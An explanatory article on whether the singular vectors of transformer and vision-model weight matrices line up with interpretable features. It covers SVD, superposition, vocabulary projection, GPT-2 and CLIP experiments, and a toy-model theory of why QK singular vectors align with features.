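# Are the singular vectors of weight matrices a privileged basis for interpreting neural networks?

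## What singular vectors are and what "privileged" can mean

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple terms. Each term consists of an input direction, an output direction and a number for the strength of the link between them. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the strengths are its singular values. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, store what they learn in large matrices of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have applied SVD to these matrices in the hope that the singular vectors would correspond to meaningful concepts, such as place names or the past tense. Other researchers doubt that they do. The disagreement is partly factual, but it also arises because people use "privileged" for at least three different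 properties of a set of axes.

### How a transformer block uses its matrices

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that vocabulary item, and every layer then adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers can pass results to one another only through it. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it multiplies its result by another matrix and adds the product back in. After the last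 layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each transformer block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. To settle how strongly token i attends to token j, the head multiplies the stream of token i by a matrix W_Q, giving a "query", multiplies the stream of token j by a matrix W_K, giving a "key", and takes the dot product of the two. Written out, the score is

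(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j.

The head uses the query and the key only to compute attention scores. These scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, so Elhage and colleagues treat the product as one object, the QK matrix. A softmax then converts the scores into weights that sum to one.

To copy information, the head multiplies each attended token's stream by W_V, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by W_O before adding it to the stream of token i. There is no nonlinear function between W_V and W_O, so a single product, the OV matrix W_O W_V, again fully determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The QK matrix determines where that information comes from, and one can study either matrix while holding the other fixed.

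Both products have low rank for their size. Most of the small models in that paper have a residual stream of 768 dimensions and heads of 64 dimensions each. A head's QK and OV matrices are then 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64, so each matrix responds to at most 64 independent directions and maps any vector orthogonal to them to zero.

The MLP layer does not collapse in this way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its computation as W_out g(W_in x), where the matrix W_in reads from the stream, the nonlinear function g acts on each resulting number separately, and the matrix W_out writes back to the stream. A common simple choice of g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit after g is a neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.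 The layer's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its column of W_out. Because g prevents W_in and W_out from being multiplied into a single matrix, an SVD of an MLP layer is an SVD of one of the two.

This account leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads from it. Most work on weights also leaves it out, on the grounds that its fixed part can be folded into the neighbouring matrices and the rest only changes the overall scale.

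### The decomposition

The SVD writes a matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where r is the rank of W. The v's are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. The u's are output directions, also of length one and also mutually orthogonal. The σ's are positive numbers, by convention in descending order. Multiplying W by an input x therefore comes down to three steps for each term: measure how much of x lies along vᵢ (the dot product vᵢ · x), scale that amount by σᵢ, and produce that much of uᵢ. Then add up the terms. Since the v's are orthogonal, an input that lies wholly along v₁ triggers the first term and no other.

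We can find the singular vectors one at a time. Among all inputs of length one, v₁ is the one that W stretches the most, σ₁ is the length of its output, and u₁ is the output's direction. Each later v is the input of length one that W stretches most among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The outputs are also orthogonal to each other. If W v₁ and W v₂ were not, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer output than W v₁, but v₁ was chosen to give the longest output.

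For example, let W be the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 5). Its singular values are √40, about 6.32, and √10, about 3.16. The input directions are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the output directions are u₁ = (1, 2)/√5 and u₂ = (2, −1)/√5. The first term, √40 u₁v₁ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (4, 4). The second term, √10 u₂v₂ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1). The two add up to W. For the input (1, 0), which lies halfway between the two input directions, the first term gives (2, 4) and the second gives (2, −1). Their sum is (4, 3), the first column of W.

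A matrix can be split into terms of this kind in many other ways. The simplest is column by column. W sends (1, 0) to (4, 3) and (0, 1) to (0, 5), which gives another sum of two input-output pairs. For an attention head, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses a split that comes directly from how the model stores its weights. It pairs each of the 64 or so query dimensions with the matching key dimension and calls the resulting vectors "subheads". This split has as many terms as the SVD and gives the same QK matrix, but its directions are different. In general, if W = AB, then W = (AM)(M⁻¹B) for every invertible M, and each M gives another list of pairs. The SVD is the split whose directions are orthogonal on both the input and output sides.

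Keeping only the k terms of the SVD with the largest singular values also gives a matrix as close to W as any matrix of rank k can be, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This is the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936. In the example, the squared entries of W add up to 50. The first SVD term accounts for 40 and the second for 10, so keeping only the first leaves an error of 10, whereas keeping only one column leaves an error of 25. The textbook chapter *Bases and Matrices in the SVD* describes the terms as coming "in order of importance", which is right for approximating a matrix. The order may not reflect importance to a language model's behaviour, because the theorem gives equal weight to every input direction, including those the model's activations rarely take.

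What a singular vector describes depends on which matrix it comes from. With the sizes used above and a hidden layer four times as wide as the stream, the possibilities are these:

| Matrix | Size | Pairs, at most | Right singular vector v | Left singular vector u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 768 × 768 | 64 | direction in the attended token's stream | direction in the attending token's stream |
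| OV | 768 × 768 | 64 | direction read from the attended token | direction written to the attending token |
| W_in | 3,072 × 768 | 768 | direction read from the stream | pattern across neurons |
| W_out | 768 × 3,072 | 768 | pattern across neurons | direction written to the stream |

The words "input" and "output" only loosely describe the singular vectors of QK. The attention score is a sum of terms σᵢ (uᵢ · x_i)(vᵢ · x_j), so a pair of singular vectors raises the score when the attending token's component along uᵢ and the attended token's component along vᵢ have the same sign.

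### Features, superposition and vocabulary projection

The hope is that singular vectors are features, but whether they are depends on how "feature" is defined. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for units of information in a model's activations that represent human-interpretable properties of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, require a vector that keeps the same meaning across inputs and has "some functional role in the model". Following this last definition, a feature here is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for something and has a role in what the model computes. Without the second requirement,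 a singular vector would count as a feature just because it looked meaningful to a human reader, even if it had no role in the computation.

Treating features as directions assumes that when several features are present, the stream contains the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Considerable evidence supports this in many cases, though some features seem to need a plane or a slightly larger subspace instead of a single line.

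A space of 768 dimensions has room for 768 directions at exact right angles to each other and vastly more that are nearly at right angles, which a model can also use. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. In the simplest demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

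Five feature directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength therefore interferes with the others, producing a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias (a constant subtracted beforehand) can remove the small positive ones. Errors get through mainly when several features are active together, which is why it matters that features are rarely active. The SVD returns at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix, all orthogonal, no matter how many features the model represents.

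Researchers often use vocabulary projection to interpret a direction. The unembedding turns the final residual stream into token scores. Since layers only add to the stream, researchers can apply the same matrix to any single vector a layer writes and list the tokens whose scores that vector raises or lowers most. If the top tokens for some u of an OV matrix are "Paris, Rome, Madrid", the head might seem to write capital cities. The SVD doesn't fix the sign of each pair of singular vectors, so the tokens at the bottom of the list matter as much as those at the top.

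Dar and colleagues extended the method from vectors that layers write to all the weights of a transformer, working mostly with GPT-2, a small language model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. For directions that a layer reads, the exact calculation requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. The usual candidate, the pseudo-inverse, gave poor results once they cut the list of some 50,000 tokens down to a readable few, so they used the transpose instead. The method is therefore an approximation for these directions, though it works tolerably in practice. Their best evidence that the projections carry information comes from moving weights between models. They took the weights of a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and used the vocabulary to translate them into a different model that had only had general training. In 30% of cases, this produced a classifier with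 about 70% accuracy without further training. The result supports using the vocabulary as a common coordinate system for weights, but it doesn't show that any single direction with a coherent list of tokens is a unit the model works with, because a mixture of two related features can also have a coherent list.

### Three questions inside one word

A set of axes is privileged if something distinguishes it from the other sets that span the same space. Calling it privileged is meaningless without specifying what distinguishes it. For singular vectors, the three candidates are the algebra of the matrix, the architecture and training of the network, and the features the model uses.

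If no two singular values are equal, W determines each pair of singular vectors except for sign, since reversing uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves their product unchanged. (Where singular values coincide, W determines only the space that the corresponding vectors span.) The factors in W = AB, by contrast, depend on a free choice of M. But this uniqueness is a property of matrices in general. Even before the network has learned anything, a weight matrix filled with random numbers almost certainly has distinct singular values and therefore singular vectors that are unique up to sign.

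In transformer research, the term "privileged basis" originally concerned architecture. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues use it where something in a model's design encourages features to line up with particular axes. Their standard example is a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU. Ferrando and colleagues show why such a function matters. If a network only multiplies by one matrix and then another, rotating the vector in between and undoing the rotation in the second matrix leaves the output unchanged. This no longer works if there is a ReLU between the matrices. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

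The architecture singles out certain axes in the hidden layer of an MLP, but these are the neurons, and nothing makes the singular vectors of W_in or W_out coincide with them. The residual stream has no such axes, since one could rotate it together with every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. Gradient descent might still align weights with features without the architecture requiring it, but whether it does must be settled by theory and experiment, and the existence of the SVD is not evidence either way. Even where the architecture favours certain axes, features need not align with them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues warn in the superposition paper that a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment.

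Interpretability researchers ultimately want singular vectors to coincide with the features the model uses. The earlier matrix with rows (4, 0) and (3, 5) could be the OV matrix of a tiny model with two features, "country" along (1, 0) and "year" along (0, 1). The head turns the first into (4, 3) and the second into (0, 5). The input singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, that is, country plus year and country minus year. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 in size with both features, which is the worst possible match in two dimensions. The SVD can't return the features themselves because its directions must be orthogonal in both the input and the output, and the features' outputs are not orthogonal. A second model could have the same matrix but features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which match the singular vectors exactly. The difference between the two models lies in what earlier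 layers write to the residual stream and what later layers do with the result.

Franco and colleagues make this sense of "privileged" measurable for QK matrices by counting a singular vector as aligned with a feature when their cosine similarity is high. They point out that finding such alignment across a whole head would be surprising in two ways. It would be surprising for even one singular vector to match a feature, and several singular vectors could match several features only if the features were themselves nearly orthogonal, which superposition gives some reason to doubt. A weaker result is also possible, in which a few singular vectors together span the subspace where a feature lies, though none of them points along it. That would help locate features but would not justify interpreting the vectors one at a time.

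The algebraic sense in which singular vectors are privileged therefore doesn't settle the other two questions, and researchers have drawn three different conclusions about how to interpret these vectors. The first is that they can be read as the model's own concepts. For example, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats the singular vectors of MLP matrices as "detectors" of input patterns, each coupled to an "effector" that carries output meaning. The second is that singular vectors span useful spaces but are one choice of axes among many, like the unrotated factors of factor analysis, a statistical method whose users routinely rotate their axes before interpreting them. The third is that no set of orthogonal axes, rotated or not, can give each feature its own axis, because the model has more features than its space has dimensions.

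## The view that singular vectors can be read as concepts

The SVD ranks directions by how strongly a weight matrix acts along them. If a model represents concepts as directions in the residual stream, the top-ranked directions are a natural place to look for them. Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture made this argument in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022). They expected to find some of a model's main directions this way, but not all.

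The SVD is attractive because the other candidate units of analysis have problems. Millidge and Black tried reading individual neurons first and found that most mixed several unrelated topics. Even *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which starts from neurons, has to rotate their weight vectors to get readable directions. The main alternative today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs take a lot of computation to train, and Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, cite evidence that two SAEs trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries. The SVD needs no training or data, and according to *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, it identifies the dominant pathways in GPT-2's MLP layers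 orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network.

The best argument for the view is that in GPT-2 the output directions from the SVD of an OV matrix often pick out words that belong together, although nothing in the procedure favours readable results. The SVD is computed from the matrix alone, without the vocabulary or any text, so there is no obvious reason to expect this.

### Reading the weights of GPT-2

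Millidge and Black compute the SVD of a weight matrix and keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, which are the output directions for an OV matrix or W_out and the input directions for W_in. They then apply vocabulary projection to each vector and its negative, and look for a common theme among the top tokens for each.

Most of their examples come from GPT-2-medium, a model of about 300 million parameters with 24 blocks and 16 heads in each. These are four heads from layer 22, near the end of the model:

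| Head | Apparent topic of the whole head | Some of its singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | writing and media | writing (2nd); recordings (3rd and 4th); journals, newspapers and reading (5th and 6th); social media, especially Twitter (7th) |
| 15 | groups and organisations | playing (2nd); musicians, theatre and film-makers (3rd); organisations and teams (5th) |
| 8 | places | countries, cities and localities, but also computer operating systems |
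| 3 | none | cold; rain; hunting; killing and the undead; dogs and other animals |

The first two rows show the pattern they found most often, in which a head covers a broad topic and its singular vectors cover different parts of it. The two ends of a vector usually cover related things, such as hearing and listening, but occasionally they cover opposites. For example, one direction in head 3 has fire words at one end and ice words at the other. Some heads were much harder to interpret and showed little beyond punctuation patterns.

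The singular vectors of an MLP matrix cover more subjects than those of an attention head, as expected when a layer has 16 heads but only one MLP. A single W_in matrix had one vector for politics, another for online business, and many more for other subjects. Readable vectors also appear further down the ranking than in attention heads, but there are few after about the hundredth. Millidge and Black suggested that either the MLPs store little meaning beyond that point or projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal it. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that even the smallest singular values of transformer weights differ from those of random matrices, so the later vectors aren't necessarily noise.

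Two of the failures bear on the argument itself. The first is that the top singular vector almost never expresses a concept. It tends to have the most common tokens in the language at one end and the rarest at the other. The reason for looking at singular vectors was that the matrix acts most strongly along the top ones, yet the top one is the least readable. It may still have an important role, since token frequency matters a great deal for predicting tokens. In that case, a large singular value is a sign that a direction is important to the model, not that it represents a concept a person would recognise.

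The method also worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black guessed that these matrices mostly handle syntax and position. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and no list of words would describe this rule because it applies to any token. If they are right, a singular vector can have a clear function and still produce a meaningless list, so vocabulary projection will miss some features that the SVD has found.

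### How many directions are readable

To go beyond individual examples, Millidge and Black labelled by hand the first 40 singular vectors of W_in in each of GPT-2-medium's 24 layers, 960 in all. This took about six hours, or roughly 20 seconds per vector. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected vectors that clearly combined several themes, as well as most borderline cases.

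The share of interpretable vectors rose almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Within a layer, it was low for the first vector, highest for those in the middle of the 40, and lower again towards the end. Millidge and Black remarked that the mixed vectors they had rejected are evidence against the idea that every singular vector represents a single concept.

Hand labelling was too slow for larger models, so they used GPT-3, the strongest language model readily available to them at the time. One prompt, written like a verbal aptitude test question, asked what a list of tokens had in common and allowed "nothing" as an answer. A second prompt asked whether the proposed answer was right. A vector counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 found something in common and then confirmed its answer. They tested the first 30 singular vectors of every MLP matrix in the small, medium and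 large versions of GPT-2, all of which have fewer than a billion parameters.

By this measure, 40 to 50% of the vectors in early layers were interpretable, rising to 80 to 90% in late layers. Averaged over layers, the figure was about 70 to 80% at every position from the first vector to the thirtieth. The post also gives this range for the top 50 vectors in later layers, and people often quote "70 to 80%" as its result. That figure dates from 2022, comes from models that were small even then, and depends heavily on who labelled the vectors.

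The human labellers found the first vector uninterpretable and the later ones less interpretable than those in the middle, while GPT-3's labels showed no difference by position. Millidge and Black called this "a major inconsistency" and left it unexplained. Their prompt may account for part of it. The first worked example they gave GPT-3 was a list of very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and "to", and several punctuation marks. The sample answer was that most of these words are prepositions, though only five of the fifteen are. A first singular vector produces this sort of list, so the example taught GPT-3 to label as interpretable the kind of list that the human labellers had rejected.

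Millidge and Black also acknowledged that GPT-3 tended to label lists with themes they didn't have, and that the second prompt only partly corrected this. They had no correct answers to check its labels against, found many of their own labels debatable, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. The percentages are therefore uncertain and probably too high. The increase with depth is better supported, because it appears in both sets of labels.

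A coherent list of top tokens can also leave most of a singular vector undescribed. In another experiment, Millidge and Black searched the weights for a topic by embedding some words and finding the singular vectors most similar to the result. When they searched with a vector's own top tokens, they recovered a direction with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the original. That is far above chance in a space of this size, but such a direction accounts for just a quarter of the vector's squared length.

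### What the comparison with random matrices shows

Millidge and Black also applied their method to matrices of Gaussian random numbers and saw no themes. This suggests that a careful human reader does not find a theme in just any list of fifteen tokens. They did not report GPT-3's score on the random matrices, which would have shown how often it found themes where there were none.

The comparison doesn't show that the singular vectors are the right directions within a trained matrix. A head in GPT-2-medium can write only to a subspace of the residual stream, with at most 64 of the stream's 1,024 dimensions. Training determines this subspace, whereas a random matrix writes to a random one. If the trained subspace is about media, many directions in it will produce media words, whether or not they are singular vectors.

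Vocabulary projection is linear, so a token's score on the direction halfway between head 10's vectors for recordings and for journals is the sum of its scores on those two vectors, divided by √2. A token that scores 10 on the first vector and 0 on the second scores about 7 on the new direction, which could easily keep it near the top. The new list would contain recording words and journal words, and a reader might reasonably label it "media". We can't tell from this whether separate concepts for recordings and journals or a single media concept is closer to how the model works.

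Readable singular vectors are stronger evidence for these particular axes when the matrix is less unified. Head 3, for example, has no overall topic. The list for a direction halfway between "dogs" and "rain" would presumably contain words from both, and Millidge and Black's rules would reject it as a mixture. The MLP matrices are similar, since their singular vectors cover unrelated subjects that seemed well separated. A proper test would label other axes of the same matrices by the same rules, which Millidge and Black did not do.

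Readable lists can also come from word statistics alone. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting dimensions also have recognisable topics, at least after the axes are rotated. A language model learns from the same kind of co-occurrence, so some of the themes in its weights, particularly the loose ones that Millidge and Black described as "association clusters", may reflect which words tend to appear together rather than concepts that the model uses as units.

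### Later work on language models and the effect of depth

Other researchers have since found readable singular vectors. *Traveling Words* (2023) examined both the input and output sides of OV matrices, whereas Millidge and Black had read only the output side. One head's vectors were mostly about jobs and industries. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found OV directions that favour gendered pronouns, and they regard such directions as fixed "logit receptors" that adjust the scores of particular tokens. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports that recognisable concepts can also be decoded from the singular vectors of a linear map that reproduces a whole model's output on one input. Those vectors change with the input, so they are less informative about any single weight matrix.

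*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix itself. Vocabulary projection is exact here, because each output direction is already a list of token scores. The paper calls the singular directions "the fundamental axes" of token selection. They are the axes along which the unembedding amplifies the residual stream most and least, but that makes them privileged only in the algebraic sense.

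*Traveling Words* also found more interpretable heads in later layers, with none in layer 0 of its model, one in layer 5, and all but three in layer 11. Millidge and Black attributed the increase with depth to the model gradually turning raw tokens into meaning, so that its later weights act on concepts people recognise. This explanation fits their observation that early layers had more directions for adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, punctuation and fragments of words.

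The other possible explanation is that vocabulary projection becomes more accurate with depth. It treats every direction as if the model were about to convert it into token scores, which is nearly true in the last layer and much less so in the first. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the technique's main limitation and warns that it may fail in models whose representations rotate substantially from layer to layer.

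In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) estimate the size of the effect in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They added directions to the stream at different depths and compared the ranking of the resulting changes in final token scores with the ranking that vocabulary projection predicts. For directions written by MLP layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.15 and 0.54 in layers 9 to 12, and 0.91 in the last layer. They took their directions from the SVDs of blocks of columns rather than whole matrices, but the projection they tested works the same way for any direction.

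These numbers suggest that in early layers, a direction's token list is almost useless for predicting its effect on the model's output. An early direction with an unreadable list may therefore still carry a concept, and one with a readable list may do something quite different from what the list suggests. Part of the increase in readability with depth could still come from the model itself, but labels based on vocabulary projection can't separate that from the projection working better in later layers.

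Manvi and Tajreen also report a comparison that seems to count against the singular vectors of whole matrices. They measured the average share of a layer's actual output that lies along each direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, directions from column blocks averaged 12.2%, while an equal number of whole-matrix singular vectors averaged only 1.5%. Most of this gap comes from the measure. The singular vectors of one matrix are orthogonal, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. With the default settings, which give 36 directions for this matrix, they can't average more than 2.8%. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so their shares can include the same part of the output more than once. They must overlap here, because 36 shares of 12.2% add up to more than four times the output. Despite their low average, the 36 whole-matrix vectors together cover about 54% of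 the output.

### The same idea in vision models

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar view of vision models slightly earlier, in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*. They studied convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, so they turned it into a matrix by making each filter a row, with one column for every value in the image patch that the filter covers. For example, a layer with 32 filters covering 3 × 3 patches of a greyscale image becomes a 32 × 9 matrix with at most nine input singular vectors. Each of these vectors is a small patch pattern, and the layer amplifies or weakens whatever matches it.

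To interpret these patterns, they looked for images that produce a strong response along a singular vector and generated artificial images that maximise that response. They also recorded which vectors respond strongly to most images of a given class. In a small network for handwritten digits, some vectors in an early layer responded strongly to all ten digits and others to only a few. In a later layer, the vectors with the two largest singular values were associated with recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight. In VGG-16, a larger network trained on photographs, the artificial images for animal classes had softer edges than those for vehicles.

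These are illustrations, with no score for interpretability and no labelled sample. Praggastis and colleagues also cite an earlier, contrary finding that axes close to the neurons are more meaningful than randomly rotated ones, but they argue that the singular vectors still better describe what the layer does to its input. In a comment on Millidge and Black's post, Brown reported that the singular vectors were "at times" more interpretable than neurons, and that the top one was again systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16 it tended to respond to something like fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. The parallel with common words in GPT-2 suggests that the first singular vector often reflects whatever is most widespread in the data.

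The most detailed evidence in vision comes from Gentile and colleagues' study of CLIP, a model that learns to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. CLIP's text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector in that space, so the researchers could label directions with a richer vocabulary than single tokens. They computed the SVD of the OV matrices in the last four layers of one CLIP vision transformer. With 16 heads per layer and 64 singular vectors per head, they had 4,096 output directions to label. They used the 1.35 million entries of ConceptNet, a public database of words and phrases, as possible labels.

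Gentile and colleagues describe each vector as a weighted sum of five database entries. They found that simply listing the closest entries, the direct equivalent of Millidge and Black's method, often captured only part of a vector. If the database had no entry for "red apple", for instance, the vector might be labeled only "red" or "apple". Their algorithm first picks the closest entry and works out what part of the vector it leaves unexplained. It then picks a next entry that both fits the unexplained part well and is similar to the entries already chosen.

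Many heads in the last two layers had a recognisable subject, such as colours, materials, places, people or letters of the alphabet. The labels for the colour head's top output direction were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Heads with the same subjects appeared in CLIP models of other sizes. Some labels are less consistent. In the materials head, one direction combines steel with drinks, and the entries for another, which the paper summarises as "glass", include "vodka luges" and "nanotherapeutics".

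OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini rated how coherent each set of five entries was. The ratings were good, but the algorithm had already selected the entries partly for their similarity to one another. When Gentile and colleagues chose entries only for how well they reconstruct the vector, the reconstruction improved but the sets became less coherent, so some of the coherence comes from the labelling rule rather than the singular vectors. The weights in each sum must also be positive, so a label describes only one end of a direction whose sign is arbitrary. In a less circular test, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the images most similar to each singular vector from a collection of 12 million and had a model judge whether the images matched the label. Agreement was high, especially in the last layer.

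Labels again fitted better in later layers, and Gentile and colleagues give the same two explanations that apply to GPT-2. Later layers may carry more abstract content, which suits a database of concepts. The projection into the shared space also comes from the end of the model, so it distorts directions from earlier layers.

They then used the labels to edit the model. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a seabird on land, and a classifier that relies on the background gets these wrong. GPT-5-mini picked out the singular vectors whose labels concerned backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. They compared the results, in per cent correct, with removing the same number of singular values at random and with removing whole heads chosen by TextSpan, an older method based on activations:

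| Change to the model | All images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| random singular values removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| singular vectors labelled as background removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels carry information about what the model does, since random removal made the model slightly worse. But removing whole heads, without using singular vectors, achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which heads process backgrounds, and dividing heads into singular vectors added 2.6 points for the worst group.

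Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. Suppressing vectors labelled as unsafe raised the share of unsafe images that the model answered with safe text from 38.9% to 40.4%, while a model trained for that purpose reached 62.3%. The researchers did not label and edit a different set of axes within the same heads in any of these experiments, so the gains could be due to well-chosen subspaces as much as to well-chosen singular vectors.

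## Why training might line singular vectors up with features

Nothing in a transformer's design makes features lie along singular vectors, so any explanation would have to come from training. Franco and colleagues propose one for QK matrices. They trained a small model whose features an observer can read off directly, and proved three theorems about simplified versions of it. In their account, a head that has to respond to one pair of features ends up with a QK matrix built almost entirely from that pair. Training also pushes the features of several pairs towards right angles, which lets those pairs fit into the same matrix.

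### A model with visible features

The model adds a single attention head to the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has N features, each a vector of D numbers that forms one column of a matrix W. In each token, each feature is active with probability p, and each active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. The token is r = Wf, where f lists the strengths. One part of the training loss measures how badly the model recovers f from r using ReLU(Wᵀr + b), where b is a list of learned biases. This part falls when the features interfere less with one another.

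The other part trains the head. The head scores a query token r against a key token s as rᵀΩs, where Ω is its QK matrix. Franco and colleagues choose what the head should attend to by filling in a table of numbers T_ij. The target score for r and s is the sum, over all i and j, of

T_ij × (strength of feature i in r) × (strength of feature j in s).

The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the head's attention weights and the weights that the target scores would produce. The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus a constant λ times the attention loss. Training adjusts W along with W_Q and W_K, so the features can move towards the singular vectors and the singular vectors can move towards the features.

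With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no head, the features settle into ten pairs of opposite vectors, one pair per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning the features as a group extend equally in every direction. The researchers then added the head and set a single entry of the table, T₀₁, to 1, so the head should attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. Its left singular vector lay along feature 0 and its right singular vector along feature 1, and both features had become orthogonal to the other 18.

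A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 target pairs, with target values falling in equal steps from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. Because these 40 features are mutually orthogonal, they take up 40 of the 50 dimensions, leaving only ten for the other 60 features.

Franco and colleagues tracked a training run with 20 features, 10 dimensions and four target pairs. The pairs aligned one after another, starting with the highest target. The first left singular vector aligned with feature 0 by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The second left singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, when feature 1 moved abruptly towards a position orthogonal to feature 0. The later pairs followed the same pattern, and all four were aligned by step 10,000. The SVD therefore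 works in this model partly because training moves the features to fit the head.

The result held with 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, head dimensions from 4 to 10, values of λ spanning two orders of magnitude, and five random seeds. In the default setting p is 0.52, so a token contains about ten features at once and the head almost never receives one on its own. Alignment persisted down to a probability of about 0.038 but failed at 0.02, where a given pair occurs too rarely for the model to learn it. This failure is a concern because superposition is worthwhile when features are rare. However, alignment also took longer to appear as features became rarer, and language models train for far longer than the 10,000 to 80,000 steps used here.

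Franco and colleagues also tried rotary position encoding, which most current language models use. This encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. They trained a head on three pairs whose targets ignored position and one whose target varied with distance. All four pairs aligned with the singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero. This was a single preliminary experiment with a context of 16 tokens.

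### The three theorems

The first theorem concerns a head with one target pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, while all features stay fixed. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the query features, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ, which records how far the features as a group extend in each direction. Σ_Y is the same for the key features. At the minimum of the attention loss, the QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are

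u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

The factor Σ_X⁻¹ "whitens" the feature, shrinking it along directions where the features are crowded and stretching it along directions where they are sparse, so the singular vector is usually tilted away from the feature. For example, if the features are the four plane vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and −(1, 1)/√2, then Σ_X has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). For x₁ = (1, 0), the formula gives u ∝ (2/3, −1/3), which points along (2, −1). The cosine between u and x₁ is 2/√5, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

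The tilt makes the head a better detector. Ideally, the detecting direction would have a dot product of 1 with x₁ and 0 with the other three features. The best multiple of x₁ is (0.5, 0), which has dot products of 0.5 with x₁, 0 with (0, 1) and about ±0.35 with the two diagonal features, for a total squared error of 0.5. The whitened vector (2/3, −1/3) has dot products of 0.67, −0.33 and about ±0.24, which lowers the total squared error to 0.33. So even in this ideal case, the singular vector, which the head uses to detect a feature, differs from the direction in which earlier layers write that feature.

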